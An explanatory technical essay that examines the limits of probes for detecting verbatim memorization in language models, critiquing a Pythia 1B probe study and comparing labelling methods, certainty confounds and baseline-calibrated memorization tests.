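# The limits of probes for verbatim memorization in language models: other architectures, other datasets, memorized formats and memorized facts

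## What a memorization probe reads, and three things a model can memorize

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, and it can reproduce some of that text word for word, which researchers call memorization. A memorization probe is a small classifier that takes numbers the model computes internally while processing a text and uses them to estimate whether the model is reproducing its training data.

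Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on one small model, Pythia 1B, and reported 99.9% accuracy for word-for-word recitation. Slonski left open whether similar accuracy holds for other models, other collections of text, or material that a model has memorized in a looser form.

### From text to activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one is split into pieces. In Slonski's example, "giraffe" becomes "gira" and "ffe". The tokenizer, which splits the text, differs between model families. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe the Pythia models, which they built for research on how training works. They used a tokenizer fitted to the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and trained the models on the same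 collection.

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token on its list as the possible next one. To generate text, software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. (Always picking the most probable token goes by the name of greedy decoding.) Loss measures how badly a prediction went. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

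loss = −ln(p)

Suppose the text so far is "Four score and seven years". If the model gives "ago" a probability of 0.99, the loss on that token is 0.01. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.135 it is 2. Training adjusts the model's parameters, about a billion in Pythia 1B, to reduce the average loss over the training text.

Between the input and the output probabilities lies a stack of layers, 16 of them in Pythia 1B. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the work of these layers as a series of additions to a running vector, the residual stream. In Pythia 1B this vector has 2,048 numbers for each token, and each layer updates it like this:

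new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because attention only reaches backwards, the vector at a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Sizes vary a good deal between models. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, examines one with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the stream.

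An activation is any intermediate number the model computes. A coordinate is a single number in the residual stream. A neuron is a number in the middle of an MLP. The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and the outputs of that function are the neurons. The MLP then scales a fixed vector for each neuron by that neuron's value and adds the sum of the scaled vectors to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for these MLP values, whereas Slonski also uses it for a coordinate of the residual stream.

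*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the usual argument for examining neurons one at a time. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a meaningful feature of the text has some reason to line up with a single neuron. This reason doesn't apply to the residual stream, where a feature may well be spread over many coordinates that a probe has to combine to read it.

A linear probe does the combining. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

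score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w the list of weights and b the constant. In the common version, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses, the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a toy model has three activations per token, and the probe has weights (1.5, −2, 1) and b = −3. At a token with activations (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 3 + 2 + 0.5 − 3 = 2.5, which becomes 0.92, meaning the text is probably memorized. At a token with activations (0.5, 1, 0.5), the score is 0.75 − 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −3.75, which becomes 0.02.

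A probe on Pythia 1B's residual stream works the same way, with 2,048 weights. Training finds weights that give high scores to tokens labelled as memorized and low scores to the others. The resulting weighted sum separates the two groups, but the difference it detects may not be memorization.

### Verbatim text, formats and facts

Verbatim memorization is the plainest case. The model reproduces a passage word for word because the passage was in its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by splitting a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, giving the model the prefix, and letting it continue by greedy decoding. If the output matches the suffix exactly, the passage is extractable. In the paper's example, the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model produces the number when given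 the first four words.

A real example is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, which Slonski lists among the passages that Pythia 1B has memorized. One would prompt the model with "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought forth" and check whether it continues word for word with "on this continent, a new nation" and what follows.

The required match length is a convention. Carlini and colleagues required 50 tokens, while *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation with the Pythia models. The result also depends on how much of the passage the model is given as a prompt. On a test set in which Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-represented duplicated text, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the sequences from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. A failed test is therefore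 weak evidence that the model has not memorized the passage. A capable model can also pass the test on some text that was never in its training data, which is the starting point of *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026).

Exact matching also counts a suffix with one wrong comma as a complete failure. Newer work, including *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), therefore scores the probability that the model gives to the whole suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This score is still very sensitive to small changes in token probability. Fifty tokens at 0.99 each give a 61% chance of the exact suffix, but at 0.9 each the chance is about 0.5%.

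Format-based memorization is looser, because the model has stored a fixed template whose slots change from one instance to the next. For example, a web shop might print "Be the first to review the Alder Desk Lamp. Your email address will not be published." on one page and the same text with "Tern Kettle" as the product name on the next. A model trained on thousands of such pages may predict every word except the product name with near certainty, so its loss stays close to zero except for a jump at the name. Slonski found real text of this sort on websites that reuse a template and change only the name and specifications.

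Such text is easily mistaken for verbatim memorization. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) hand-sorted sequences that Pythia 6.9B reproduced exactly although they were very rare in the training data. Templates made up 54% of them, usually with the variable part already in the prompt. Once "Alder Desk Lamp" is in the prompt, the model only has to copy it into the right place, and the exact-continuation test counts the page as memorized even though the model may never have stored that particular page.

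"Template" does not always mean this. Prashanth and colleagues have a category called reconstruction, in which a model learns a pattern and fills in the gaps, but the patterns they count are repetitions ("Go Go Go") and counting sequences. Unlike the shop's two sentences, these require no stored wording.

Knowledge memorization means that the model has stored a fact and can produce it in wordings that its training data did not contain. A model might complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" merely because that exact sentence is common on the web. Correct answers to differently worded questions, such as which city the Australian parliament sits in or where a new ambassador to Australia should look for a flat, suggest that the model has stored the fact and not just the sentence.

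Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same test in *FictionalQA*. They train models on documents about invented events, so that the answers cannot have come from anywhere else, and then ask questions about those events. They report that models very often learn facts without memorizing any of the documents verbatim, which they call factual memorization. They use a third term, stylistic memorization, for output that resembles training text in surface form but not in content. These are the closest published definitions for what Slonski calls "knowledge" and "format-based" memorization without defining either, although "stylistic" is broader than "format-based" because it also covers a tendency to use particular words.

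A single text can involve all three kinds of memorization. Hartmann, Suri and Bindschaedler (2023), in *SoK*, also list ideas and algorithms, distributional properties and alignment goals among the things a model can memorize.

### Why not just look at the loss?

Reading activations is laborious and requires access to the model's internals. The loss is much easier to get and is close to zero on a memorized passage, but it can also be close to zero for many other reasons.

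A model can be confident of the next word without having memorized the document it comes from. After the common phrase "at the end of the", it can be quite sure of "day". It can also be confident because it is copying from the prompt. In an extreme case, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, a text and asked the model to repeat it. The model repeated 3,000 training texts and 3,000 comparable texts from outside the training data equally well. Easy patterns also make a model confident, since "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25:" has only one sensible continuation. So do memorized facts. As in the Canberra example, a model that has stored a fact will be confident of the answer even in a sentence it is not reciting.

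The loss can also be misleading in the opposite direction. On the shop template, a few badly predicted product names can raise the average loss for a text that the model has otherwise memorized word for word.

Slonski looks inside the model because these routes to a confident prediction may involve different computations even when the output is the same. A probe could then distinguish "ago" in the Gettysburg Address from "day" in a stock phrase, although both have a loss near zero. This is a reasonable hope, but it assumes that reciting is a distinct process, which Huang and colleagues doubt. They replaced parts of the model's internal state at the prompt with state from unrelated text, and found that only some tokens of a memorized passage depended on the replaced state. Ordinary language modelling produced the rest. If they are right, there is not always a clear answer to whether the model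 is reciting a given token, even in a passage that passes the exact-continuation test.

### Who would use such a probe

Privacy auditors are the obvious users of a memorization probe. Carlini and colleagues count the exposure of personal data among the main harms of memorization, and an auditor would like to find a memorized phone number before the model is released. A miss is more serious than a false alarm, because the released model will print the number for anyone who types the right prefix, while a false alarm mostly wastes effort on harmless text. But a home address is also a fact, and a probe that only detects recitation could miss it if the model reveals it in wording that matches no training document.

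False positives and false negatives both matter in copyright disputes. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports a judgment of 11 November 2025 that memorizing song lyrics inside a model is itself an act of reproduction, as is delivering them to a user. OpenAI has appealed, and according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) it argues that its models store no copies that anyone could simply call up. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* describes a later case in which a Munich court again found that Suno's models had memorized protected songs. If the law considers a model's contents as well as its output, the results of a probe meant to detect memorization could become evidence. A false positive would then support an accusation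 of copying based on stock phrases, and a false negative would help clear a company whose model does contain the lyrics.

People who run benchmarks have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact problem details for certain tasks in this programming benchmark, so the scores partly measured exposure to the test. Slonski proposes using the probe to detect such exposure. If the probe misses a memorized answer, the inflated score stands, and if it flags an answer that the model worked out itself, a valid result is discarded.

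All of these users would be pointing the probe at models and texts of their own, and some of them care about more than exact wording. Two of the limitations in Slonski's paper concern exactly that:

- The probes are specific to the model architecture and the dataset of the experiments, and they "may require adjustments" for others.
- The method mainly detects verbatim memorization, and format-based or knowledge memorization "may be more challenging" to identify.

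Slonski offered both as caveats, but trained no probe on a second model and reported no detection rate for formats or facts. "Adjustments" might mean moving a threshold or starting again with new labels, and an auditor can't tell which from the paper's experiments.

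## How a probe with 99.9% accuracy was built

A probe needs far more labelled tokens than a person can supply. Slonski therefore sorted a small set of texts by hand and used them to find one neuron whose value differs between memorized and other text. Slonski then applied a threshold to that neuron's value to label two million tokens from a much larger collection. The probes were trained on those labels and reached 99.9% accuracy on further labels of the same kind.

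### A hand-labelled set and a single neuron

The hand-sorted set began with texts that a model is likely to have seen many times, such as famous speeches, Bible passages, licences, nursery rhymes and song lyrics. Slonski tried each one on Pythia 1B and kept 100 that the model predicted with very high confidence. Each has a matched control, a text of the same genre, style and length that the model has not memorized. A suitable control for the Gettysburg Address is a less famous speech, like the one in the paper that begins "At the end of your life, you will never regret". Random web text would be a poor control because famous passages come from a handful of genres, so a detector could tell them from random text just by recognizing scripture or legal prose.

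Each token is labeled separately, because a model may have memorized only part of a passage. The dataset includes only the last token of each word, because a model will predict "ffe" after "gira" whether or not it is reciting, and such completions would make the comparison less clear. No text contributes more than 100 tokens, which keeps one long document, like the US Constitution, from dominating the dataset. This left 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized.

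Slonski then compared every activation in the model across the two halves and ranked them by Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two group averages in units of the typical spread within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √[((n₁ − 1)·SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)·SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

M₁ and M₂ are the averages of one activation on memorized and other tokens, SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens. Because each group has 5,000 tokens, the pooled variance is the average of the two variances. If a neuron averages −3 on memorized tokens and 1 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, d is −4. The ranking uses only the absolute value of d.

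The paper treats a d of 1 or more as effective separation, which is a lenient standard. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold classifies only 69% of tokens correctly at d = 1 and 98% at d = 4. Reaching 99% requires a d of about 4.7.

Many activations passed the threshold of 1, and the MLPs had the largest share of them. In layer 10, the best single neuron separated memorized from other tokens with 99% accuracy. Pythia 1B has about 131,000 such neurons (8,192 in each of 16 layers). Slonski mentions no separate test tokens at this step, and choosing the best of so many neurons slightly inflates its measured accuracy. But chance can't explain 99% accuracy across 200 different texts. If the neuron doesn't detect memorization, it is because it responds to something else that the famous texts share and their controls lack.

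The paper's illustrations show neuron 6181 of this layer on a scale from −6 to 2, with a threshold at −1.3. Memorized tokens fall below the threshold and the others above it. The nonlinear function in Pythia's MLPs never returns less than about −0.17, so these values must be its inputs rather than its outputs, which are what people usually call neurons. An input of −6 gives an output of almost zero. The neuron is therefore nearly off during recitation, which makes it a useful indicator of memorization but an unlikely source of the recited words.

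### Two million labels from neuron 1857

A neuron that separates the hand-labelled tokens well may still label web text badly. Slonski noticed that some activations respond to a broader property, such as certainty, which can have causes other than memorization. To rule these out, Slonski also included texts in which a model is confident for other reasons, such as repetition, pattern matching and knowledge retrieval, and labelled them "not memorized". After manual and automated tests, Slonski chose neuron 1857, also in the MLP of layer 10. Slonski calls it the most reliable candidate but doesn't report its accuracy on the hand-labelled tokens; the 99% figure is for the neuron with the highest d.

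The larger body of text came from SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens. Cerebras, the chip company that made it, explains in *SlimPajama* that it started from an older collection, RedPajama, and cut 49.6% of the bytes, mostly by removing duplicates. Slonski drew 200,000 samples at random, about 400 million tokens, and left out the GitHub portion because code has different patterns from ordinary text. Slonski then ran the samples through Pythia 1B and looked for stretches of at least ten tokens in which neuron 1857 stayed on the memorized side of its threshold. These became the memorized class, and stretches on the other side became the not-memorized class. Sequences that qualified as memorized despite an average loss above 2 went into a separate file for inspection. Each class ended up with one million tokens.

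The ten-token rule would remove practically all of the neuron's errors if they were scattered at random. If the neuron were on the wrong side of the threshold for 5% of tokens, for example, the chance of ten errors in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The rule can't remove errors that persist through a whole phrase, and the separate file contained some of these, in calls to action and disclaimers. The rule also drops stretches where the neuron's value keeps crossing the threshold. These are probably the hardest to classify, and they are missing from both the training tokens and the test tokens from the same pool.

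Slonski trained linear probes and two-layer probes on each type of activation in the model. A two-layer probe computes several weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero and takes a weighted sum of the results, so it can detect combinations such as high certainty without repetition. The probes reached 99.9% accuracy on tokens from the same labelled dataset. Accuracy was very high after layer 3 and approached 100% in later layers.

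### Agreement with a neuron

The labels for both the training and test tokens came from neuron 1857. The 99.9% accuracy therefore measures how often the probe agrees with the neuron, not how often the neuron's labels are correct.

The paper doesn't report how often the neuron is right, so suppose it labels 95% of tokens correctly. Out of 100,000 tokens, it then gets 95,000 right, and the probe's label differs from the neuron's on 100. The probe's true accuracy is between 94.9%, if the neuron was right on all 100 of those tokens, and 95.1%, if it was wrong on all of them, because with only two classes, a label that differs from a wrong one must be right.

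A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, because training tends to average out random errors in them. But such a classifier disagrees with the labels where they are wrong, so a perfect probe would agree with this hypothetical neuron on only 95% of tokens. The actual probe agrees with neuron 1857 on 99.9% of tokens, so it can have corrected at most one label in a thousand. It has almost certainly learned any systematic errors the neuron makes on this text.

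The model's architecture also gives reason to expect close agreement. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the residual stream, rescaled to a standard size. In Pythia, a layer's MLP and attention take the same vector as input, a design Biderman and colleagues chose to make training more efficient. The previous layer's output therefore already contains everything neuron 1857 responds to. A linear probe on that output could match the labels almost perfectly by learning the neuron's weights, and it would do so just as well if the neuron tracked legal language.

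That can't explain the high accuracy after layer 3, which comes well before the neuron. Something in the early stream already predicts the label, and Slonski suggests it is likely the kind of text. The memorized tokens come from particular sources such as books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the others can come from anywhere, so a probe can gain accuracy by recognizing the kind of text. Scores on speeches alone fit this explanation. After layer 3, the average score on a scale from 0 to 100 was 80 for memorized speeches and 32 for the others. By layer 9, the averages were 99.8 and 0.2.

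The labels are also independent of what Pythia saw in training, because SlimPajama is a different collection from the Pile. About 79% of SlimPajama is web pages from two crawls, by the count in *SlimPajama-6B*, with smaller shares of code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. Some of it overlaps with the Pile. *SlimPajama*, the dataset card by Soboleva, Al-Khateeb and colleagues (2023), lists Books3 and PG-19 as the sources of the dataset's books, and the Pile contains both. SlimPajama still contains a copy of the Gettysburg Address after deduplication, so there are memorized passages to find. But a passage that neuron 1857 marks may not have been in the Pile, and Slonski doesn't report searching the Pile for such passages.

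### Labels from the training corpus

Such a search was already feasible before the probe was built. Biderman and colleagues had published a tool with the Pythia models that rebuilds the training data batch by batch. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) had also measured memorization across the whole Pythia family in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* and released the data. According to Prashanth and colleagues, who used the data, it covers every sequence in the Pile that passes the 32-token version of the continuation test.

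*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) takes its labels from this release. For each Pythia model it examines, it selects 32 sequences in each of four classes, based on whether the model passes the continuation test and how often the continuation occurs in the Pile. These labels are not defined by any neuron's activation, so a probe trained on them would not be learning to reproduce one.

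Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained linear probes on text from the Pile. They sampled 4,000 documents, measured what fraction of each continuation Pythia 70M predicts correctly, and treated the 30 highest-scoring documents as memorized. These averaged 98%, while controls from the same parts of the Pile averaged 35%. They tested the probe on each text and its control after training it on the rest. At the best layer, it was right 96.5% of the time, compared with an average of 56% with shuffled labels. This is lower than 99.9%, on a much smaller model and with few training texts, but anyone can check the labels. Of the 30 memorized texts, 28 came from GitHub, the portion of SlimPajama that Slonski left out.

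Huang and colleagues know even more exactly what text their models were trained on. They continued training partly trained Pythia models and inserted 100 sequences from web pages newer than the Pile, after checking that none shared as much as 50 characters with the Pile. The sequences therefore appeared in training only where the experimenters inserted them.

Corpus labels have weaknesses too. The continuation test depends on the length of the prompt and applies to a whole sequence, whereas a neuron has a value at every token, which is convenient when a model has memorized only part of a passage. Finding a passage in the corpus shows only that the model has seen it. Both tools would still have worked well as a spot check. Looking up a few hundred of neuron 1857's marked passages in the corpus, and testing whether the model continues them, would have given an error rate for the labels.

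### The test on hand-picked texts

Slonski did test the probes on labels that don't come from a neuron. A curated set paired memorized and unmemorized texts of the same kind, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the genre, and the two-layer probe's accuracy stayed near 100%. This is the paper's best evidence that the probe detects memorization, and it suggests that the invented 95% is pessimistic, at least for famous passages.

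However, the set is similar to the one used to find the neuron. The paper doesn't make clear whether it contains new texts or the original 100 pairs, which were used to select the labelling neuron. Even if the texts are new, half are speeches that the model has memorized and predicts with very high confidence, with an average loss of 0.15, and the other half are speeches it doesn't know. An auditor could probably tell the two halves apart by the loss alone, so the set is a weak test of the case that motivated the probe, which is text with a low loss that the model has not memorized.

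Matching by genre also leaves differences in wording, which a probe can use. Rupa and Andy measured this on seven memorized texts, mostly licences and code, each with a paraphrase as its control. They took the accuracy of probes at separating memorized text from its paraphrase and subtracted their accuracy at separating two different paraphrases, neither memorized. In the trained Pythia 70M, the difference averaged 32 percentage points across layers. In a copy with random parameters, which cannot have memorized anything, it still averaged 19. The untrained copy's difference was largest after the first layer and gone by the last, where the trained model's was still 24 points. Slonski reports no comparison with an untrained model. On this evidence, high accuracy in late layers is much better support for a memorization signal than high accuracy after layer 3.

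### Stopping the recitation

The paper's other argument is causal. A probe might detect only a by-product of recitation, and removing a by-product would not stop the recitation. Slonski argues that if changing the activations along the probe's direction does stop it, then the probe has detected something that helps to cause it.

Let h be the vector of activations at a token, u the probe's weights rescaled to length 1, and p = h·u the amount of h that lies along them. The intervention replaces h with

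h − α·p²·u

where α sets the strength. Squaring p concentrates the effect on tokens with a large p. With α = 0.1, a token at p = 1 only drops to 0.9, while a token at p = 10 loses exactly 10 and ends at zero. At p = 20 the formula subtracts 40 and leaves −20, so it can push a token far past the point where the signal is gone. Each layer and type of activation can have its own α. Slonski chose the values with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them. The goal of the search was to raise the loss on memorized text to the level of other text while leaving the loss on other text where it was.

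In the line from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech about children who will one day "live in a nation", Pythia 1B normally predicts "nation" with near certainty. After the intervention, its top predictions were "house" at 22% and "place" at 11%, followed by "world", "home" and "city". These words make sense in the sentence, which is good evidence that the intervention didn't simply wreck the model.

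These results are weaker evidence about the probe, because the search targeted exactly this outcome and the squared term is designed to have little effect on tokens with a small p. Showing how much depends on the probe's direction would require a control that pushes the same tokens equally hard in random directions, which Slonski does not report.

Rupa and Andy got nearly the opposite result on Pythia 70M. At the layer where their probe worked best, they subtracted p·u from h, removing its component along the probe's direction. The memorization-specific advantage at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model kept reciting the texts. Across the seven texts, the average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116, about the same as a drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.80. Later layers partly restored the signal.

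The experiments differ too much for one to refute the other. Slonski used a larger model, searched for the best intervention strength and could push tokens well past zero, whereas Rupa and Andy removed one direction at one layer. But Rupa and Andy's result shows that a probe can detect memorization from a direction that the model hardly needs for reciting. The causal argument for Pythia 1B therefore depends on the intervention used, and can't be assumed to hold for a new probe just because that probe is accurate.

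### A coordinate that tracks certainty

Coordinate 1668 of the residual stream consistently ranked highest by Cohen's d across the layers. It separates memorized tokens from others very well, but Slonski concluded that it tracks certainty in general. Its values are unusually large from layer 4 onwards, and they are smaller when the model is more certain of the next token. At layer 13, their correlation with the probability of the model's top prediction is about −0.7. Memorization lowers the values, but so do repetition, completing a half-finished word and retrieving knowledge.

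Language models commonly have a few coordinates with extreme values that serve a general function. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) searched the last layer of eight models for coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Pythia 12B has 36 of them among its 5,120. Setting these to zero cut the model's next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. With only these 36 kept, the model made 195 different predictions, most often "the", compared with about 7,500 for the intact model. The study did not include Pythia 1B, so coordinate 1668 may be of another type. However, its signal grows when the model's prediction is uncertain, and a preference for common words would make sense in such a signal.

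The probe may have learned to detect certainty instead of memorization. The search for memorization first turned up a signal of certainty, coordinate 1668, which is also one of the 2,048 inputs to a probe on the residual stream. The hand-labelled set included confident but unmemorized texts to prevent this confusion, but they influenced only the choice of labelling neuron. The probe was trained to separate recited passages from web text on the other side of the labelling threshold. Most of that web text was presumably less predictable, so a large weight on certainty would improve the probe's accuracy.

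If neuron 1857 correctly labels passages that the model predicts confidently but has not memorized, a probe that relied on the model's certainty would mislabel them, and 99.9% accuracy leaves room for few such errors. How far this rules out reliance on certainty depends on how many of the million unmemorized tokens the model predicts confidently, which the paper does not report.

Slonski used the same method to train probes for repetition, and their accuracy was close to 100%. At the output of layer 11, more than half of the coordinates separated repeated text from other text. Half of the residual stream is unlikely to be reserved for repetition, and Slonski takes this as a sign that many activations serve several purposes. Besides the caveats about other models and looser forms of memorization, Slonski therefore adds a third, that the probes may be capturing more than memorization or repetition.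 A probe that responded to any kind of confident prediction would do well on famous speeches and their controls but fail on text that is easy to predict for other reasons.

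## Telling memorized text from predictable text

Taking labels from the training corpus instead of a neuron doesn't solve the problem of confident predictions. A passage in the corpus can be so predictable that the model would continue it word for word without having seen it. If such passages go into a probe's positive class, the probe may learn to detect confidence rather than memorization.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, explain this with Bayes' rule. If p is a prompt and s is its continuation in the training data, then

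P(s | p) = P(s) · P(p | s) / P(p)

P(s | p) can be large because s belongs with this particular prompt, which makes P(p | s) / P(p) large, as one expects of a memorized passage. It can also be large because s is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large. In the paper's example, a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training data, but the model could produce it just because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name.

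A method can also mislead when the text is not a common phrase. Cooper and colleagues tried an earlier technique that counts a text as memorized if it can find a shorter string of tokens that makes the model output the text. With a slightly relaxed criterion for success, they found a 14-token string that makes Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token string for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ends. The model may have memorized the Gretzky line, but this technique can't show that, because it also succeeds on Brunson's remark.

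### Comparing with text the model has never seen

Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of check into a formal test. They measure how readily the model produces comparable text that was not in its training data, which is the predictability baseline. A training passage counts as memorized only if its probability is too high for the baseline to explain. The test has six steps:

1. Choose the training passages to test and split each into a prompt and a continuation.
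2. Collect N controls, which are passages from the same kind of source, with the same format and length, that were not in the training data.
3. Score every passage in both groups by the probability that the model gives to the whole continuation after the prompt.
4. Choose a false-positive rate α, the acceptable chance of calling a passage memorized when it is no different from the controls.
5. Multiply α by N + 1, round down to get a whole number K, and use the K-th highest control score as the threshold.
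6. Call a training passage memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

If a passage is no different from the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it scores above the K-th highest control is therefore K/(N + 1), which is at most α. With 5,000 controls and an α of 0.1%, K is 5, so a training passage has to score above the fifth-highest control.

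They ran this test on OLMo 2 32B, which has a public training corpus. They took 5,000 training passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Given 50-token prompts and using greedy decoding, the model exactly reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the training passages. The rate for the controls was 1.84%, about a quarter as high.

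With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The second figure comes from a single control, which contained text from the training data, so the real baseline is lower.

The probability of a continuation can be compared with any threshold, unlike an exact match, which either occurs or doesn't. At an α of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.95 for 10-token continuations and 0.0000089 for 50-token ones. The 10-token threshold is so high because some of the 10-token controls are very easy to guess. A 50-token continuation reaches its threshold if the model gives each token a probability of about 0.79. With these thresholds, about 2.7% of the 50-token continuations in the training data count as memorized, compared with 1.2% of the 10-token ones, although the model reproduces far fewer of the 50-token ones exactly.

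### How guessed passages distort a probe

Suppose a researcher takes 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo's training data and labels 754 of them as memorized because the model reproduces their next 10 tokens. At the control rate, the model would have reproduced about 184 of the 10,000 without having seen any of them. Assume for simplicity that the model guessed exactly 184 of the 754 and memorized the other 570. As negatives, the researcher takes 754 passages that the model failed to reproduce, none of them memorized.

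A perfect memorization probe would accept the 570 memorized completions and reject the 184 guessed ones. It would match 76% of the positive labels and all of the negative ones, for a measured accuracy of 88%. A probe that detects every correct completion, whether memorized or guessed, would score 100%. Training on these labels would also favour this second probe, even though it is worse at detecting memorization.

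Longer passages make the labels more accurate. With 50-token continuations, about 4 of the 74 positives would be guesses, so the perfect probe would score 97%, but the other probe would still score 100%. Only negatives that the model completes correctly without having memorized them can show that this other probe doesn't detect memorization itself. The matched comparison includes some of these, since OLMo correctly completed about 90 of the 5,000 controls in the 10-token experiment.

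The 184 may not all be errors, because a model can memorize a passage that it could also have guessed. The comparison doesn't identify which reproduced passages were memorized. The 24% applies only to this model, Wikipedia and 10-token continuations. Slonski's labelled stretches were also at least ten tokens long, but they were selected by a neuron's value rather than by an exact match, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

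### Thresholds for whole books

Copyright disputes are often about a single book rather than a large sample of similar texts. For this case, Cooper and colleagues paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors, which served as controls. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, was *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They moved a window along each book, scoring 50 tokens at a time given the 50 before them, and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. Before setting the thresholds, they had to remove quotations of older texts from the controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model has almost certainly seen, and leaving those lines in would have made the threshold much too high.

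The resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They are so small because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A score of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to a probability of about 0.38 for every token, or an average loss of 0.97. Nothing in the new books' own prose scored above its threshold. Among the older books, *The Da Vinci Code* had the most text above its threshold, at 68.5%, followed by *The Hunger Games* at 53.3% and Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* at 31.3%. In the fourth, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one window scored above the threshold.

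The model would almost never print most of this text. A 95% chance of generating a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* comes out word for word. An exact-continuation test would therefore label most of the memorized text as not memorized. Slonski's hand-picked set doesn't cover this kind of text either, because its memorized speeches had an average loss of 0.15. A probe that works on those speeches may or may not recognize a passage that the model has memorized with a loss close to 1.

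The book results have no guaranteed false-positive rate, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent samples. They also depend on how closely the newer book matches the older one. If the newer book is less predictable for reasons unrelated to training, the threshold is too low and some ordinary prose will be counted as memorized. Sometimes no close match exists. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a test of his stories would have to use recent mysteries by other writers and report the substitution.

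### A cheaper test that keeps some guesses

The most direct way to find out whether a model had to see a passage in training to predict it well is to train the model again without that passage. The difference in the model's performance on the passage, averaged over training runs, is called counterfactual memorization. Measuring it requires at least one extra training run for each passage or group of passages, which is infeasible for large models.

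Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute that only requires running the finished model. A sequence counts as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The ratio measures how much more likely the continuation is after its own prompt than after an average one. To estimate P(s), they give the model 5,000 random prompts from the training data and average the probability of s. They set m to 0.01 for 4-token continuations and 0.0001 for 50-token ones, and set n for each model using the average ratio on text known to be easy to predict.

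The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization on 50 sequences from Wikipedia text, measured by retraining a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) without each sequence. That is decent for ranking sequences, but the two measures still differ on many individual ones.

On the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The highest figure is for 4-token names, many of them politicians, celebrities and countries. In a sample of 1,000 sequences from a public data-extraction contest, about 40% also failed, although each sequence occurs only once in the Pile. These shares are much higher than OLMo's 24%, but the results don't conflict, because these shares come from different models and a test with low probability cutoffs and no fixed false-positive rate.

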